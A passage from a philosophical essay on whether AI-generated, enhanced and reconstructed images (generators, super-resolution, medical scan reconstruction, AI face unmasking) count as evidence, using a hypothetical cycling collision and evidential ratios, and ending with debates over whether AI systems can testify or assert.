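Many current products put a language model between the user and the image model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, explains that the language model automatically revises the prompt. Its example prompt, "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. A revision of the nephew's prompt could likewise have added a lamp before the image model started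 drawing. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the older DALL-E 3 generator, notes that one prompt may lead to many variants because the rewriting itself is not deterministic.

Some systems also search the web before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about the request, uses live search results and can produce several images from one prompt. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers had this mode at launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) presents a generator that searches for facts and reference pictures, drafts a detailed prompt and revises its own images. In one demonstration, it restored a missing division slash in a formula. This self-correction emerged in training rather than by design, because it produced better images and so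 earned higher rewards. The model can also generate several images and keep the best, so the selection no longer has to depend on the user's beliefs.

When an image model can search the web, its pictures can depend on conditions on a particular day. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* shows an infographic that draws on real-time weather data. If the weather had been different, the infographic presumably would have been too, whatever the user expected. But search is not always on, and Google's *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* describes it as an option. Without it, the model has only its training and the prompt. Heise's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* gives December 2025 as the limit of Images 2.0's built-in knowledge. Without search, a collision after that date could affect an image only through what the user typed or uploaded.

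### The generated Lincoln

In 2023 Magnus gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat; portrait; historically accurate". The hat was little more than a pom-pom or a glow at the back of the head, but the face was roughly right. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face had no effect on this, since his prompt named Lincoln but didn't describe his face. The face was right because the training images included photographs of Lincoln. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, both those photographs and the generated portrait would have shown a different nose. The portrait therefore passes Walton's test of belief-independence, just as photographs do.

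The pom-pom does not refute this. Magnus compares it to a cut-out photograph of a hat pasted onto a photograph of Lincoln. A viewer might wrongly conclude that Lincoln wore the hat, but each part of the composite still comes mechanically from its own subject.

Magnus does not believe that looking at the generated portrait is like looking at a photograph of Lincoln, but he found this surprisingly hard to show. He argues that calling the portrait merely a picture of Lincoln, like the head on a penny, does not set it apart, because many photographs are pictures in that sense too and are still mechanical. He grants that a user's choices over many rounds make a result less mechanical, but his portrait was the first image the generator returned. The engineers' beliefs do not help either, because they were about algorithms, data sets and computing resources, and what the engineers thought about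 Lincoln mattered no more than what Magnus thought.

Magnus thinks it implausible to deny that the portrait depends on Lincoln's face just because no pixel in it corresponds to a particular point on his face at a particular time. An indirect dependence is still a dependence, as with a photograph of a photograph. The training images probably also included paintings of Lincoln, which add a small human element, but Magnus notes that the puzzle would remain if someone trained a generator on photographs alone. The fact that people wrote the captions doesn't resolve the puzzle either, because Walton's test holds beliefs fixed. If Lincoln had had no nose, people who still believed the man was Lincoln would have put his name on the noseless photographs.

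Artists have had a related dispute over whether AI-generated images are photography. Joan Fontcuberta, a Spanish conceptual artist, calls them "Second-Generation Photography" and proposes the term "Algorithmic Photography". Eldagsen and Astray (2026) object that this kind of reasoning is logically inconsistent. Both have tested the boundary between photographs and generated images, Eldagsen by submitting a generated image to a photography competition and Astray by submitting a photograph to a competition's AI category.

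### Misspelled names

The reply that Magnus accepts uses Walton's second condition, that things a viewer finds hard to tell apart must really look alike. Walton imagined a machine that takes in light and prints words. An image generator does roughly the reverse, and because it takes text as input, it makes verbal mistakes. For example, it may draw fruit when asked for an orange colour scheme.

To test this, Magnus repeated his prompt with the name spelled "Ehbruham Lynkon", and the man in the new portrait did not look much like Lincoln. Magnus had tried the idea earlier with another generator, Midjourney, in a blog post, *AI can’t let me see Karl Marx*. The correct name reliably produced pictures that looked like Marx, but "karl marks" produced a street scene, a jar of ointment, a bird on a doorknob and a scruffy man in glasses. Nobody looking at Marx, or at a photograph of him, would mistake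 him for a jar of ointment. Magnus concludes that generated images are less transparent than photographs because they allow verbal mistakes as well as visual ones.

His test would probably come out differently with a system that revises prompts. A language model given "Ehbruham Lynkon" in a request for a historically accurate portrait would very likely recognise the name and correct it. The reply still holds, because correcting a name can itself be a verbal mistake. Suppose a woman wants to see what her great-grandfather, a baker called Karl Marks, looked like. If the system treats his surname as a typing error, she gets a portrait of Karl Marx. The problem can also arise when the name is spelled correctly, because people share names and an archive may have put Lincoln's name on photographs of somebody else.

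The words of a prompt help to determine the face in a generated image. A critic could object that people also find ordinary photographs by name, and may find the wrong one. In that case, the viewer still sees whoever sat for the camera and is wrong only about who that was, because a wrong label does not change the face in a photograph.

A more serious difficulty is that Walton was writing about the mistakes viewers make, while Magnus's misspellings cause the generator to make mistakes. Someone looking at the generated Lincoln might confuse him with another gaunt, bearded man, as she might if she met him, but not with a man whose name sounded similar. Magnus acknowledges that he is asking a somewhat different question, namely what confusions were likely if things had gone wrong. His answer gives viewers a reason to be careful about whom a generated portrait shows, but it less clearly shows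 that looking at the portrait is unlike perception.

### What Lincoln looked like and what he wore

The portrait can carry information about how Lincoln generally looked without carrying any about what he wore on a given day. Magnus imagines Lincoln with a different nose, which would have appeared in every later photograph of him. But suppose Lincoln had worn a scarf one morning in 1862 and nobody had photographed or described it. The training images and captions would have been the same, and so would the generated portrait. Even a photograph of the scarf would have been one among many and would probably have made little difference.

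Aperture's *What Is Realism in the Age of AI* describes text-to-image models as averaging billions of images into a statistical representation of a concept. "Averaging" is a loose word for a process that produces sharp new pictures, but it explains what happens to the scarf. However, if a famous photograph of an event appears thousands of times in the training data, a generator may reproduce details of that particular event.

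Nobody published a picture of the collision before the generator's training ended, so the nephew's image can only show what such scenes usually look like. Suppose again that his prompt produces a lit lamp 70 times in 100. Whether the real lamp was on made no difference to the training images, to his description, which did not mention a lamp, or to the random noise. The probability that the picture shows a lit lamp is therefore the same in both cases:

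evidential ratio = 0.70 ÷ 0.70 = 1.

An insurer who gave the lamp odds of 1 to 4 before seeing the picture should keep the same odds afterwards. The invented figure of 70 does not matter, because a generator that drew lit lamps 99 times in 100 would also have a ratio of 1. Neither sharper detail nor a hundred more pictures from the same prompt would change the odds.

This calculation assumes that the insurer already knows how common lit lamps are. An insurer who didn't know might learn a little about cyclists in general from what a generator usually draws, and revise her estimate for this cyclist. But she could learn just as much from a generated picture of any other cyclist at night. This is also a poor way to learn about cyclists, because published pictures are not a fair sample of the bicycles on the road.

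The ratio can rise above 1 if the prompt contains information about the event. Suppose the nephew had talked to the cyclist, and would mention a lit lamp in his prompt 80 times in 100 if the lamp had been on, and 40 times in 100 even if it had been off, because he wants to help his relative. A prompt that mentions the lamp then has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2. Suppose also that the generator always draws a lit lamp when he mentions one, and adds one 70 times in 100 when he does not. The picture would show a lit lamp with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94 if the lamp had been on, and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.82 if it had been off, a ratio of about 1.15. The photorealistic picture is weaker evidence than the prompt because the insurer cannot tell whether the lamp came from the nephew or from the generator's learned prior, so she would do better to ask him for the prompt.

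A web search could also connect the picture to the event. If a local newspaper had published the passer-by's photograph, a system that found it might copy the point of light at the handlebars. The generated picture would then have some of the photograph's value as evidence. The insurer could not tell by looking which details the system had copied and which it had added, so she should look for the photograph itself.

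### What a generated image depicts

The nephew would probably call his image a picture of the collision, even if he accepted that it is no evidence about the lamp. Whether he is right depends on what philosophers call a standard of correctness. Terrone's *The Standard of Correctness and the Ontology of Depiction* explains that such a standard establishes which kinds of thing, individuals, features and standpoints are relevant to understanding a picture. Appearance alone can't determine which individual a picture depicts, because a portrait of one identical twin looks just as much like the other.

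Philosophers disagree about what sets a picture's standard of correctness. In *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness*, Newall (2011) reports that Richard Wollheim and Robert Hopkins appeal to the picture-maker's intention, while Dominic Lopes appeals to the source of the information in the picture. Newall holds that photographs and other pictures have different standards, but that a single rule determines both.

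Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, argues that a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to. Deepfakes are videos and pictures that deep learning algorithms produce by altering recordings or generating new ones. Pierini argues that their creators have control similar to that of people who draw or paint. A photograph, by contrast, depicts the scene that the camera recorded, whatever the photographer had in mind. Pierini extends the account to images from text-to-image systems such as DALL-E. He concludes that such images convey information as language does, through the viewer's assumptions about what the creator meant to communicate.

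On this view, the nephew's image depicts the collision because he meant it to. It is less clear whether it depicts the bicycle as having a lit lamp, since he never thought about the lamp when he wrote the prompt. If he noticed it afterwards and kept the image because it looked right, perhaps he made it part of what he meant, but if he never noticed it, he didn't intend it. A painter can also paint a lamp without thinking, but she has to put it there herself. Pierini's comparison with drawing therefore works better when the user has detailed control, as with the sketch-based generation that OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 describes, than when the image is made from two typed sentences.

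In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that generated images are strong counterexamples to the claim that a picture depicts an object only if its maker had a relevant intention about that object. One can imagine a user who has never heard of Lincoln asking for a nineteenth-century American president and getting an unmistakable Lincoln. She had no intention about Lincoln, yet most people would say the picture shows him.

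Masotti considers three solutions and finds none satisfactory. A theory of depiction could do without intentions, but he argues that generated images also provide serious counterexamples to such theories. A theory that appeals to causes, for example, might struggle because a generated stranger's face may derive partly from thousands of real people without being a picture of any of them. A theory could instead appeal to intentions differently, but Masotti doubts that this can work. The intentions of the engineers and caption writers are the obvious candidates, but they are not promising in the nephew's case because these people had never heard of the collision.

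The remaining option is that generated images depict nothing. This avoids the counterexamples, but Masotti objects that it has counterintuitive implications, including for our ethical practices. A woman who finds her face in a generated sexual image would complain that it depicts her, and it would be strange to tell her that it depicts nobody.

Pierini's practical worry applies even if this dispute is unresolved. Viewers of a photorealistic image may not know whether to treat it as a recording or as something a person meant to convey, so they may judge it by the wrong standard. OpenAI acknowledges that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could, without safeguards, allow more convincing fakes of real people, places and events. D'Isa and Manera, in *From the representationalist stance to conceptual blending in AI-generated images*, suggest that photorealistic synthesis now serves less as a trace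 of events than as a visual and linguistic resource. An insurer who read the nephew's image that way would treat it like a diagram he had drawn to explain where the van turned, and would not rely on it for information about the lamp.

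## Images reconstructed from incomplete data

The sharpened security-camera frame has one advantage over the nephew's picture, which is that it starts from light recorded at the junction. The shop's camera captured the bicycle as a blur of a few dozen pixels, and the software's output should be consistent with that blur. But many different images would fit so few pixels, so the software fills in the missing detail using what it learned from other pictures. Hospital scanners that take fewer measurements to save time have the same problem, as do phones that brighten photos of dark streets.

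### Reconstruction as inference

Let y stand for the measurement, here the pixels that the camera recorded, and x for a candidate image, meaning one detailed picture that the software might return. Distance, blur and a cheap sensor turn a detailed scene into a poor recording, and many different scenes would have left the same one. Engineers often treat the step back from y to x as a problem in probability. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) gives the standard formula:

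p(x given y) ∝ p(y given x) × p(x)

The term p(y given x) is the probability of getting this recording if the scene had looked like x, so it measures how well the candidate fits. The term p(x) is the probability that the learned prior gives to such an image. Multiplying the two for every candidate, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, gives p(x given y), the probability of each candidate in light of the recording. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".)

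A candidate image must be plausible as a photograph and also fit the recorded pixels. A sharp picture of an empty street meets only the first requirement, because an empty street would not have left the smear. A jumble of coloured dots might reproduce the recorded pixels perfectly, but hardly any photograph looks like that.

The two terms also have different sources. In *Diffusion Priors for Plasma Tomography* (2026), which applies the method to X-ray measurements of plasma, a model learns the prior once and the other term describes the measuring instrument, so the same prior works with other instruments without retraining. The prior contains no information about the particular plasma being measured, just as the shopkeeper's software learned nothing about this collision in training.

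A diffusion model can do the calculation much as it generates pictures from a prompt. Some methods alternate between making the image more plausible and bringing it closer to the measurement. Many everyday enhancers never separate the two terms. Their developers train them on pairs of degraded and clear pictures to produce the clear version from the degraded one. The result still depends on both terms, because the software has learned which clear pictures usually go with a given blur.

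### Enlarging a frame and reading a plate

Suppose the shopkeeper's software enlarges the frame fourfold in each direction, so that each recorded pixel becomes a block of 16, and that the camera recorded the average brightness of each block without noise. If a recorded pixel has a value of 100, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, the 16 new values must average 100, but many different combinations of values have that average.

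If a recorded pixel with a value of 100 is the average of a block of 16 finer pixels, those pixels could all be 100, or eight could be 50 and eight 150, because (8 × 50 + 8 × 150) ÷ 16 = 100. The flat block might be a patch of wall, and the divided block the edge of a wheel. Both fit the recorded pixel perfectly, so the probability of the recording given the block, p(y given x), is the same for both, and only the prior can separate them. If the prior makes the edge three times as probable as the flat patch, the edge remains three times as probable after the measurement.

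Neighbouring pixels usually narrow the choice. If the pixels above and below also lie between a dark area and a bright one, a single edge running through all of them is much more likely than a column of grey patches. This inference also uses the prior, but only its assumptions about how edges behave. Those assumptions hold in nearly every scene, so they are more dependable than expectations about what cyclists have on their handlebars.

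The camera may also have caught the van's number plate. Suppose one blurred digit fits a 3 and an 8 equally well, and 8s made up 60 per cent of the 3s and 8s in the training pictures. Software that returns the most probable image will draw an 8 every time. Software that picks at random, in proportion to the probabilities, will draw an 8 in about 60 per cent of runs. Both will draw a crisp digit because the digits in the training pictures were crisp, and the choice between 3 and 8 reflects how common each was in those pictures. The probability of getting an 8 is the same whichever digit was on the van, so the evidential ratio is 1.

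The sharpening also removes a warning. Anyone who looks at the original frame can see that the digit is a smudge, which is a reason not to rely on it. The blur is therefore an undercutting defeater visible in the picture. The crisp 8 gives a viewer no such reason to hesitate, although the software had no more information about the digit than she would have had from the original frame.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no processing of a recording can add information about the scene that the recording lacked. Sharpening can still make the information that is there easier to use. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, tested whether it helped software read number plates filmed by a camera on a Brazilian road. They photographed each vehicle when it was far away and again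 when it was close, so the close pictures showed the correct characters. The software got all seven characters right on 2.2 per cent of the distant plates, on 29.9 per cent of them after the best AI enlargement of a single frame, and on 85.2 per cent of the close pictures.

Enlargement helped a lot, but about seven in ten enlarged plates still produced at least one wrong character. Combining the readings from five enlarged frames raised the share of plates read entirely correctly to 42.3 per cent. Extra frames help for a different reason than enlargement does, since each one is another measurement of the same plate.

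The amount of information software can recover seems to depend more on the measurement than on the model. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues, 2026) compares five restoration models on synthetic pictures of plates seen from different angles. All five succeeded over roughly the same range of angles and failed when the camera was more than about 80 degrees off-centre both sideways and vertically.

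### Colour interpolation and phone cameras

Hopkins had seen a milder version of this problem in ordinary digital cameras. In a common type of sensor, each site on a grid measures only red, green or blue light. The camera's software estimates the missing colour values from neighbouring sites, a process called interpolation. Hopkins calls the result an "educated guess" based on which colour would typically produce those readings.

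Nobody's opinion of the scene affects the camera's estimate of the colours, so the photograph is still belief-independent. But other colours could have produced the same readings, for instance if the area had a fine pattern instead of one even shade, so the photograph can show a colour that was not there even though the camera worked as intended. Hopkins cannot attribute this error to a fault, as he does with overexposed film, so he concludes that these photographs lack the guarantee he claimed for film.

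A partly interpolated photograph still guarantees the features that the camera did not interpolate. It might guarantee the outline of a coat but not its colour. Colourised black-and-white pictures, which Millière lists among the products of deep learning, are an extreme case. In a colourised portrait from 1910, the folds of a dress come from the light that fell on the photographic plate, while its blue comes from what the model learned about dresses.

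Hopkins expected interpolation to spread and mentioned digital zoom. His argument applies more strongly to phones that add detail with a trained model, because that detail comes partly from photographs of other scenes. In the passer-by's picture, the extra brightness at the handlebars may come from the sensor, while the neat round shape of the light comes from the model. If the sensor's reading barely stood out from the noise, the model could even have added the light itself.

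One might object that Hopkins sets too high a standard. Each receptor in the central human retina also responds mainly to one range of wavelengths, and the visual system works out colours by comparing neighbouring receptors, yet people still know what colour a bus is by looking at it. Hopkins can accept this, since he allows that even handmade pictures, which offer no guarantee, can give knowledge. But without a guarantee, a viewer needs to know how often the filling-in is wrong, and about which features.

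### Invented and missing structures in medical scans

Researchers can test reconstructed medical scans much as they test enlarged photographs, by discarding some of the data from a full scan and seeing how well a model restores the image. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds a picture from a long series of signals, and taking fewer of them shortens the time a patient must lie still. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Detail* that infinitely many images fit the incomplete data. Small and rare abnormalities may be scarce in the training scans, so a model may favour healthy tissue wherever it also fits the data.

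One method, tested on knee scans in which experts had marked the abnormalities, starts from an ordinary reconstruction and searches for images that look different in suspicious areas but agree exactly with the measured data. In one example, the first image was too smooth to show a loss of cartilage, but an alternative that fitted the same measurements showed it. A detection program found more of the known abnormalities using three such images per scan than using three ordinary reconstructions. The test used software in place of doctors, but it shows that the data were consistent with the damage and that the prior had smoothed it over.

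Models also add things. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration shrank 188 CT images (X-ray cross-sections) of one patient by a factor of four and had AI models enlarge them again. They then compared 12,032 small patches with the originals. In one enlarged image, a single loop of bowel had become two. In another, some fat looked like air, which radiologists are trained to look for where it should not be.

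| Enlargement method | Patches flagged, smooth images | Patches flagged, sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| First AI model | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Second, more advanced AI model | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| Standard enlargement without AI | 36.8% | 39.0% |

In the main comparison, both AI models had been trained on smooth images, and both did worse on sharp ones. The bottom row needs careful interpretation because the measure also counts detail lost to blur. By this measure, the AI enlargements were much closer to the originals than the standard ones. However, their errors are harder to notice than blur, because an extra loop of bowel looks like real anatomy.

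The usual quality scores can miss such errors because they average over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated that erasing the trace of a small stroke (100 cubic millimetres) would change one common score by only about 0.03 decibels. Of the 263 studies they reviewed, 18 recorded both such a score and human readers' assessments of the same data. The review does not estimate how often models erase lesions in practice.

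Studies with doctors are more reassuring, though not conclusive. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists read scans from 120 patients. Some images used all the data, and others were AI reconstructions that simulated scans three or six times as fast. The radiologists rated the threefold images as sharper than the full scans, but were no better at detecting significant cancer with them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their ability to pick out patients with such a cancer was 0.86 with full data, 0.82 with the threefold images and 0.80 with the sixfold images. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but only 25 of the patients had significant cancer, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss.

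In other cases, reconstruction has helped doctors find disease. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, individual readers spotted tumours they had missed in images from another deep-learning method. Both results are compatible with Morshuis and colleagues' explanation, since a prior learned from many patients can remove the noise hiding a tumour, or remove the tumour itself if it resembles noise.

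### Faces that software completes

In January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Within hours, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him in a still from a witness's video. The generated face spread with the name Steve Grove. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), at least two men of that name who had nothing to do with the shooting became targets of public anger. One was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, and the other owned a gun shop in Missouri. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that the gun shop owner had never been to Minnesota. News organisations later identified the agent as someone else.

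It isn't clear whether the picture led people to the name. Cooper and Farid say it led to the misidentification (*AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, 2026), but NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from. The picture did give people a face to attach to the name. Grok had almost no information about the agent's face below the eyes, since a mask shows at most the rough shape of what it covers.

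Cooper and Farid measured how well such completed faces match the real ones, using face-recognition software that scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. They then removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked AI tools to restore it. The restored faces averaged 0.34 against the originals for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini. The visible half carried some information about the person, but the completed faces matched the originals much less closely than a second photograph typically would.

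In another test, ChatGPT and Gemini removed real masks from pictures of 91 US senators, and recognition software compared the resulting faces with the senators' portraits. At a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100, the software failed to match 8.1 per cent of the unmasked faces to the right senator. At a setting that wrongly matches one pair in a million, it failed to match 52.3 per cent, compared with about 0.005 per cent for ordinary pairs of photographs. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the similarity to the senator's real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. These results may be too favourable, because the models' training data probably included many pictures of senators. The figures also do not measure how often an unmasked face matches an innocent person.

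Sharpening a blurred face is more promising than inventing a hidden one, because every part of the face still affects the blurred image. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points. In *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance* (2026), software matched one blurred security-camera face to the wrong person before enhancement and the right person afterward.

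Such gains probably arise in the same way as those with number plates. Recognition software works better on clear faces, and enhancement turns the information in a blurred image into a form the software can use. However, *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on conditions and warns that an image that looks better may not be better for identification. *IQPFR* (2025), which presents a method for restoring faces, acknowledges that no method preserves identity perfectly.

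Enhancement can also distort footage when better evidence is available. After Alex Pretti was shot in Minneapolis, thousands of people shared an enhanced still of the scene. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* notes that an agent in the image has no head and somebody's leg merges into a gun. Videos from several angles already existed, and PolitiFact used them to establish that Pretti was holding a phone, not his handgun, before agents tackled him. A second camera angle can correct an error about what someone was holding, but further enhancement of the same blurred frame cannot.

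### Reconstructions of the past

Very little of a face rebuilt from a skull, or of a picture of a lost scene, comes from measurement. A skull constrains the width of the face and the position of the eyes, but it provides little evidence about the lips and none about the haircut. Ancient DNA may add some evidence about eye colour, but not about whether the person looked tired. The foundations of a Roman street fix where the walls stood, but an image of the street at noon also needs awnings, shoppers and weather.

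When y carries almost no information about a feature, p(y given x) is nearly the same for every version of it, and p(x given y) is close to p(x). The feature then has the same standing as the lamp in the nephew's picture. Researchers can check a method on the skulls of people whose photographs survive, but they have no original to compare with the reconstruction of an ancient face. Much of what makes such a picture lifelike, including the skin and the expression, is not determined by the bones.

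### A test for any reconstructed feature

A viewer can ask whether each feature of the image would have been different if the scene had been different. This test must hold the training data and everyone's beliefs fixed. Otherwise a generated picture of Lincoln would pass, because the training pictures would have been different if Lincoln had no nose. A feature passes only if a change at the junction that night would have changed it through what the camera recorded.

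The ambiguous digit fails the test because the software would have drawn the same 8 if the van had carried a 3, and the details of the unmasked agent's mouth fail too. The position of the van in the sharpened frame probably passes, because a van two metres to the left would have darkened different pixels. Viewers can learn from a feature that passes as they would from a photograph, even about something nobody noticed at the time, but a feature that fails reflects the training data, and nobody who saw the scene has vouched for it.

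A strong prior produces the same result on every run, so consistent results do not show that a feature passes. A better check is to look for alternatives, as Morshuis and colleagues do. If an image with the lamp off fits the recorded pixels as well as one with it on, the recording does not show whether the lamp was on. The insurer could also re-create the scene by placing a similar bicycle in the same spot at night, filming it with the shop's camera and running the frames through the same software.

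Suppose in such a trial the software draws a lit lamp 95 times in 100 when the lamp is on, and 60 times in 100 when it is off, because it tends to mistake gleaming chrome for a lit lamp. The feature passes, but only weakly, with an evidential ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. An insurer who gave the lamp a 20 per cent chance of having been on should raise that to about 28 per cent. She should also ask for the original frame, and she would have less to work out if the presenter marked the inferred details.

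A picture with dark handlebars would have given her much stronger evidence. In the same trial, the software leaves the lamp dark 40 times in 100 when it is off and 5 times in 100 when it is on, so a dark lamp is eight times as probable if the lamp was off. Her estimate of the probability that the lamp was on would fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The software is biased towards lit lamps, so it seldom draws a dark one unless something in the recording indicates that the lamp was off.

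## Whether an AI system can give testimony

The lamp in the nephew's picture came from the generator's learned prior and from chance, so the insurer cannot perceive from the picture whether the real lamp was on. She could still learn this from the picture by testimony, but only if somebody testified. The nephew never thought about the lamp, so the only remaining candidate is the software that drew it. Whether software can testify depends on what a testifier has to contribute.

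### Belief, reliability and assurance

On the traditional view of testimony, a speaker can pass on only knowledge she has, so she must believe what she says. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems lack genuine mental states, though he notes that some philosophers are more optimistic. That dispute does not matter for the nephew's image. Even if the generator has beliefs, we should not think it has one about this lamp, because it had no information about the lamp.

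Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing what she says. In her best-known example, a creationist schoolteacher teaches evolution accurately because that is her job, and her pupils learn from her that humans evolved. Lackey concludes that what matters is whether the statement is reliable. Habgood-Coote (2023) suggests in a note to *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that drawings may allow similar cases. The woman at the bus stop might draw a glow at the handlebars exactly as she saw it, although she has since persuaded herself that it was a reflection.

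Even if testimony doesn't require belief, Lackey's account seems to exclude machines, because she holds that we acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. Her notion of a person is broad enough to include animals, as Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Without the restriction to persons, we would have to judge AI output case by case. A system that gives the right train times 99 times in 100 would qualify, but the nephew's picture would not, because its evidential ratio for the lamp is 1.

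Richard Moran explains testimony in terms of responsibility. A speaker who tells someone that the lamp was on gives her word and makes herself answerable for the claim, and this is part of the listener's reason for believing it. Someone who hears her mention the lamp in her sleep may have good evidence that it was on, but she has given him no assurance. An AI system can testify in Moran's sense only if it can answer for its output. Because chatbots readily apologize when users correct them, much of the recent debate is about whether such an apology counts as answering for the output.

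### Function and sanction

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) ask whether AI systems can make assertions, that is, put something forward as true. They require that the system's outputs have a descriptive function (roughly, that their purpose is to be true or informative) and that the people who deal with the system can sanction it when it breaks the norms of assertion.

A language model that has only learned to predict the next word lacks a descriptive function, because its outputs are there to be probable. Developers usually train such a model further. If they train it for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (roughly, having support in sources), its outputs may acquire a descriptive function. Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models fail the requirement of sanction, which Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break down into three conditions:

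- The audience keeps track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that the audience does this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of how accurate a chatbot is, and developers use people's ratings to adjust it, but Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which losing credibility is bad for the chatbot. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button enough times to report wrong readings. People monitor its accuracy and the device responds, yet its readings still don't seem to be assertions. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests of its own, and that greater accuracy would not be enough.

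The outputs of a general-purpose image generator also seem to lack a descriptive function. Its developers train it to produce pictures that fit the prompt and please the user, whether the prompt describes a collision or a dragon. The outputs of the shopkeeper's sharpening software may have a descriptive function, because its training rewarded outputs that resembled the true picture. But depicting a lamp wrongly is no worse for the software than a wrong reading is for the thermometer.

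Williams and Bayne take the objections to chatbot assertion seriously, but they think that denying outright that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. People object to a false sentence in a chatbot's answer but not to the same sentence in a story they asked it to write, as if only the answer presented something as fact. A chatbot can also give reasons for what it said, or withdraw it, when users challenge it, much as a human speaker would. They therefore propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, which they develop by considering how children come to make assertions.

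That category may suit a chatbot better than a picture. A saved image cannot retract or defend its depiction of the lamp as lit. If the nephew asked the system why it drew the lamp lit, a language model would produce an answer, but that answer would be based on no more information about the collision than the picture was.

### Answering for a claim

Most writers on AI ethics hold that machines cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this has a consequence for knowledge. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that a speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it and behaving accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but is not going to grab a favourite toy and flee. The child does not understand what the words commit a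 speaker to.

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one must answer.
2. Machines cannot answer for their acts.
3. So machines assert nothing, and their output is not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot answer for their acts because they lack expressive bodies. We tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces and voices, and we cannot do this with a machine that has no expressive body. They admit that this explanation is controversial, but the argument depends only on the widely shared conclusion that machines are not responsible.

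The step from 3 to 4 seems to need more argument. Brandom also describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. Suppose it does so 95 times in 100 when something red is in front of it, and 5 times in 100 when nothing red is. The squawk then has an evidential ratio of 19, and a listener who knows this has an excellent reason to think something red is there, although nobody has vouched for the parrot. Sparrow and Flenady accept that she can draw this inference, but reply that she is using the parrot as a measuring instrument and is responsible for relying on it.

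This reply makes their conclusion more plausible but narrower. People who know how often a machine is right can treat its output as evidence on their own responsibility, but everyone else needs a person's word that the machine is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady think this need is easy to overlook because somebody has already vouched for nearly every machine we use.

### Cooperative speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot assert anything because they are not cooperative speakers. In the best conversations, a speaker considers what her listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for him, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. He argues that a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way cooperative speakers do in order to assert something, and that this requires discursive respect, which language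 models lack.

Almotahari argues that chatbots have no discursive respect for us because we owe them none. Respect within a joint undertaking demands reciprocity, since a person who accepts it without returning it is free riding. Someone who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing. If the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, she would owe it the same in return. Some users do feel they should be polite to chatbots, and Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't real.

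A critic could accept the verdict about the browser tab and explain it differently. Almotahari suggests that we owe language models nothing because disrespect cannot harm them. But a system might be immune to that harm and still reliably fit its output to what a user needs to know. Almotahari answers that such a system would convey knowledge in another way, perhaps as a clock does, or as macaques do with their signals. Both sides can then agree that people learn from language models but still disagree about whether they learn by being told.

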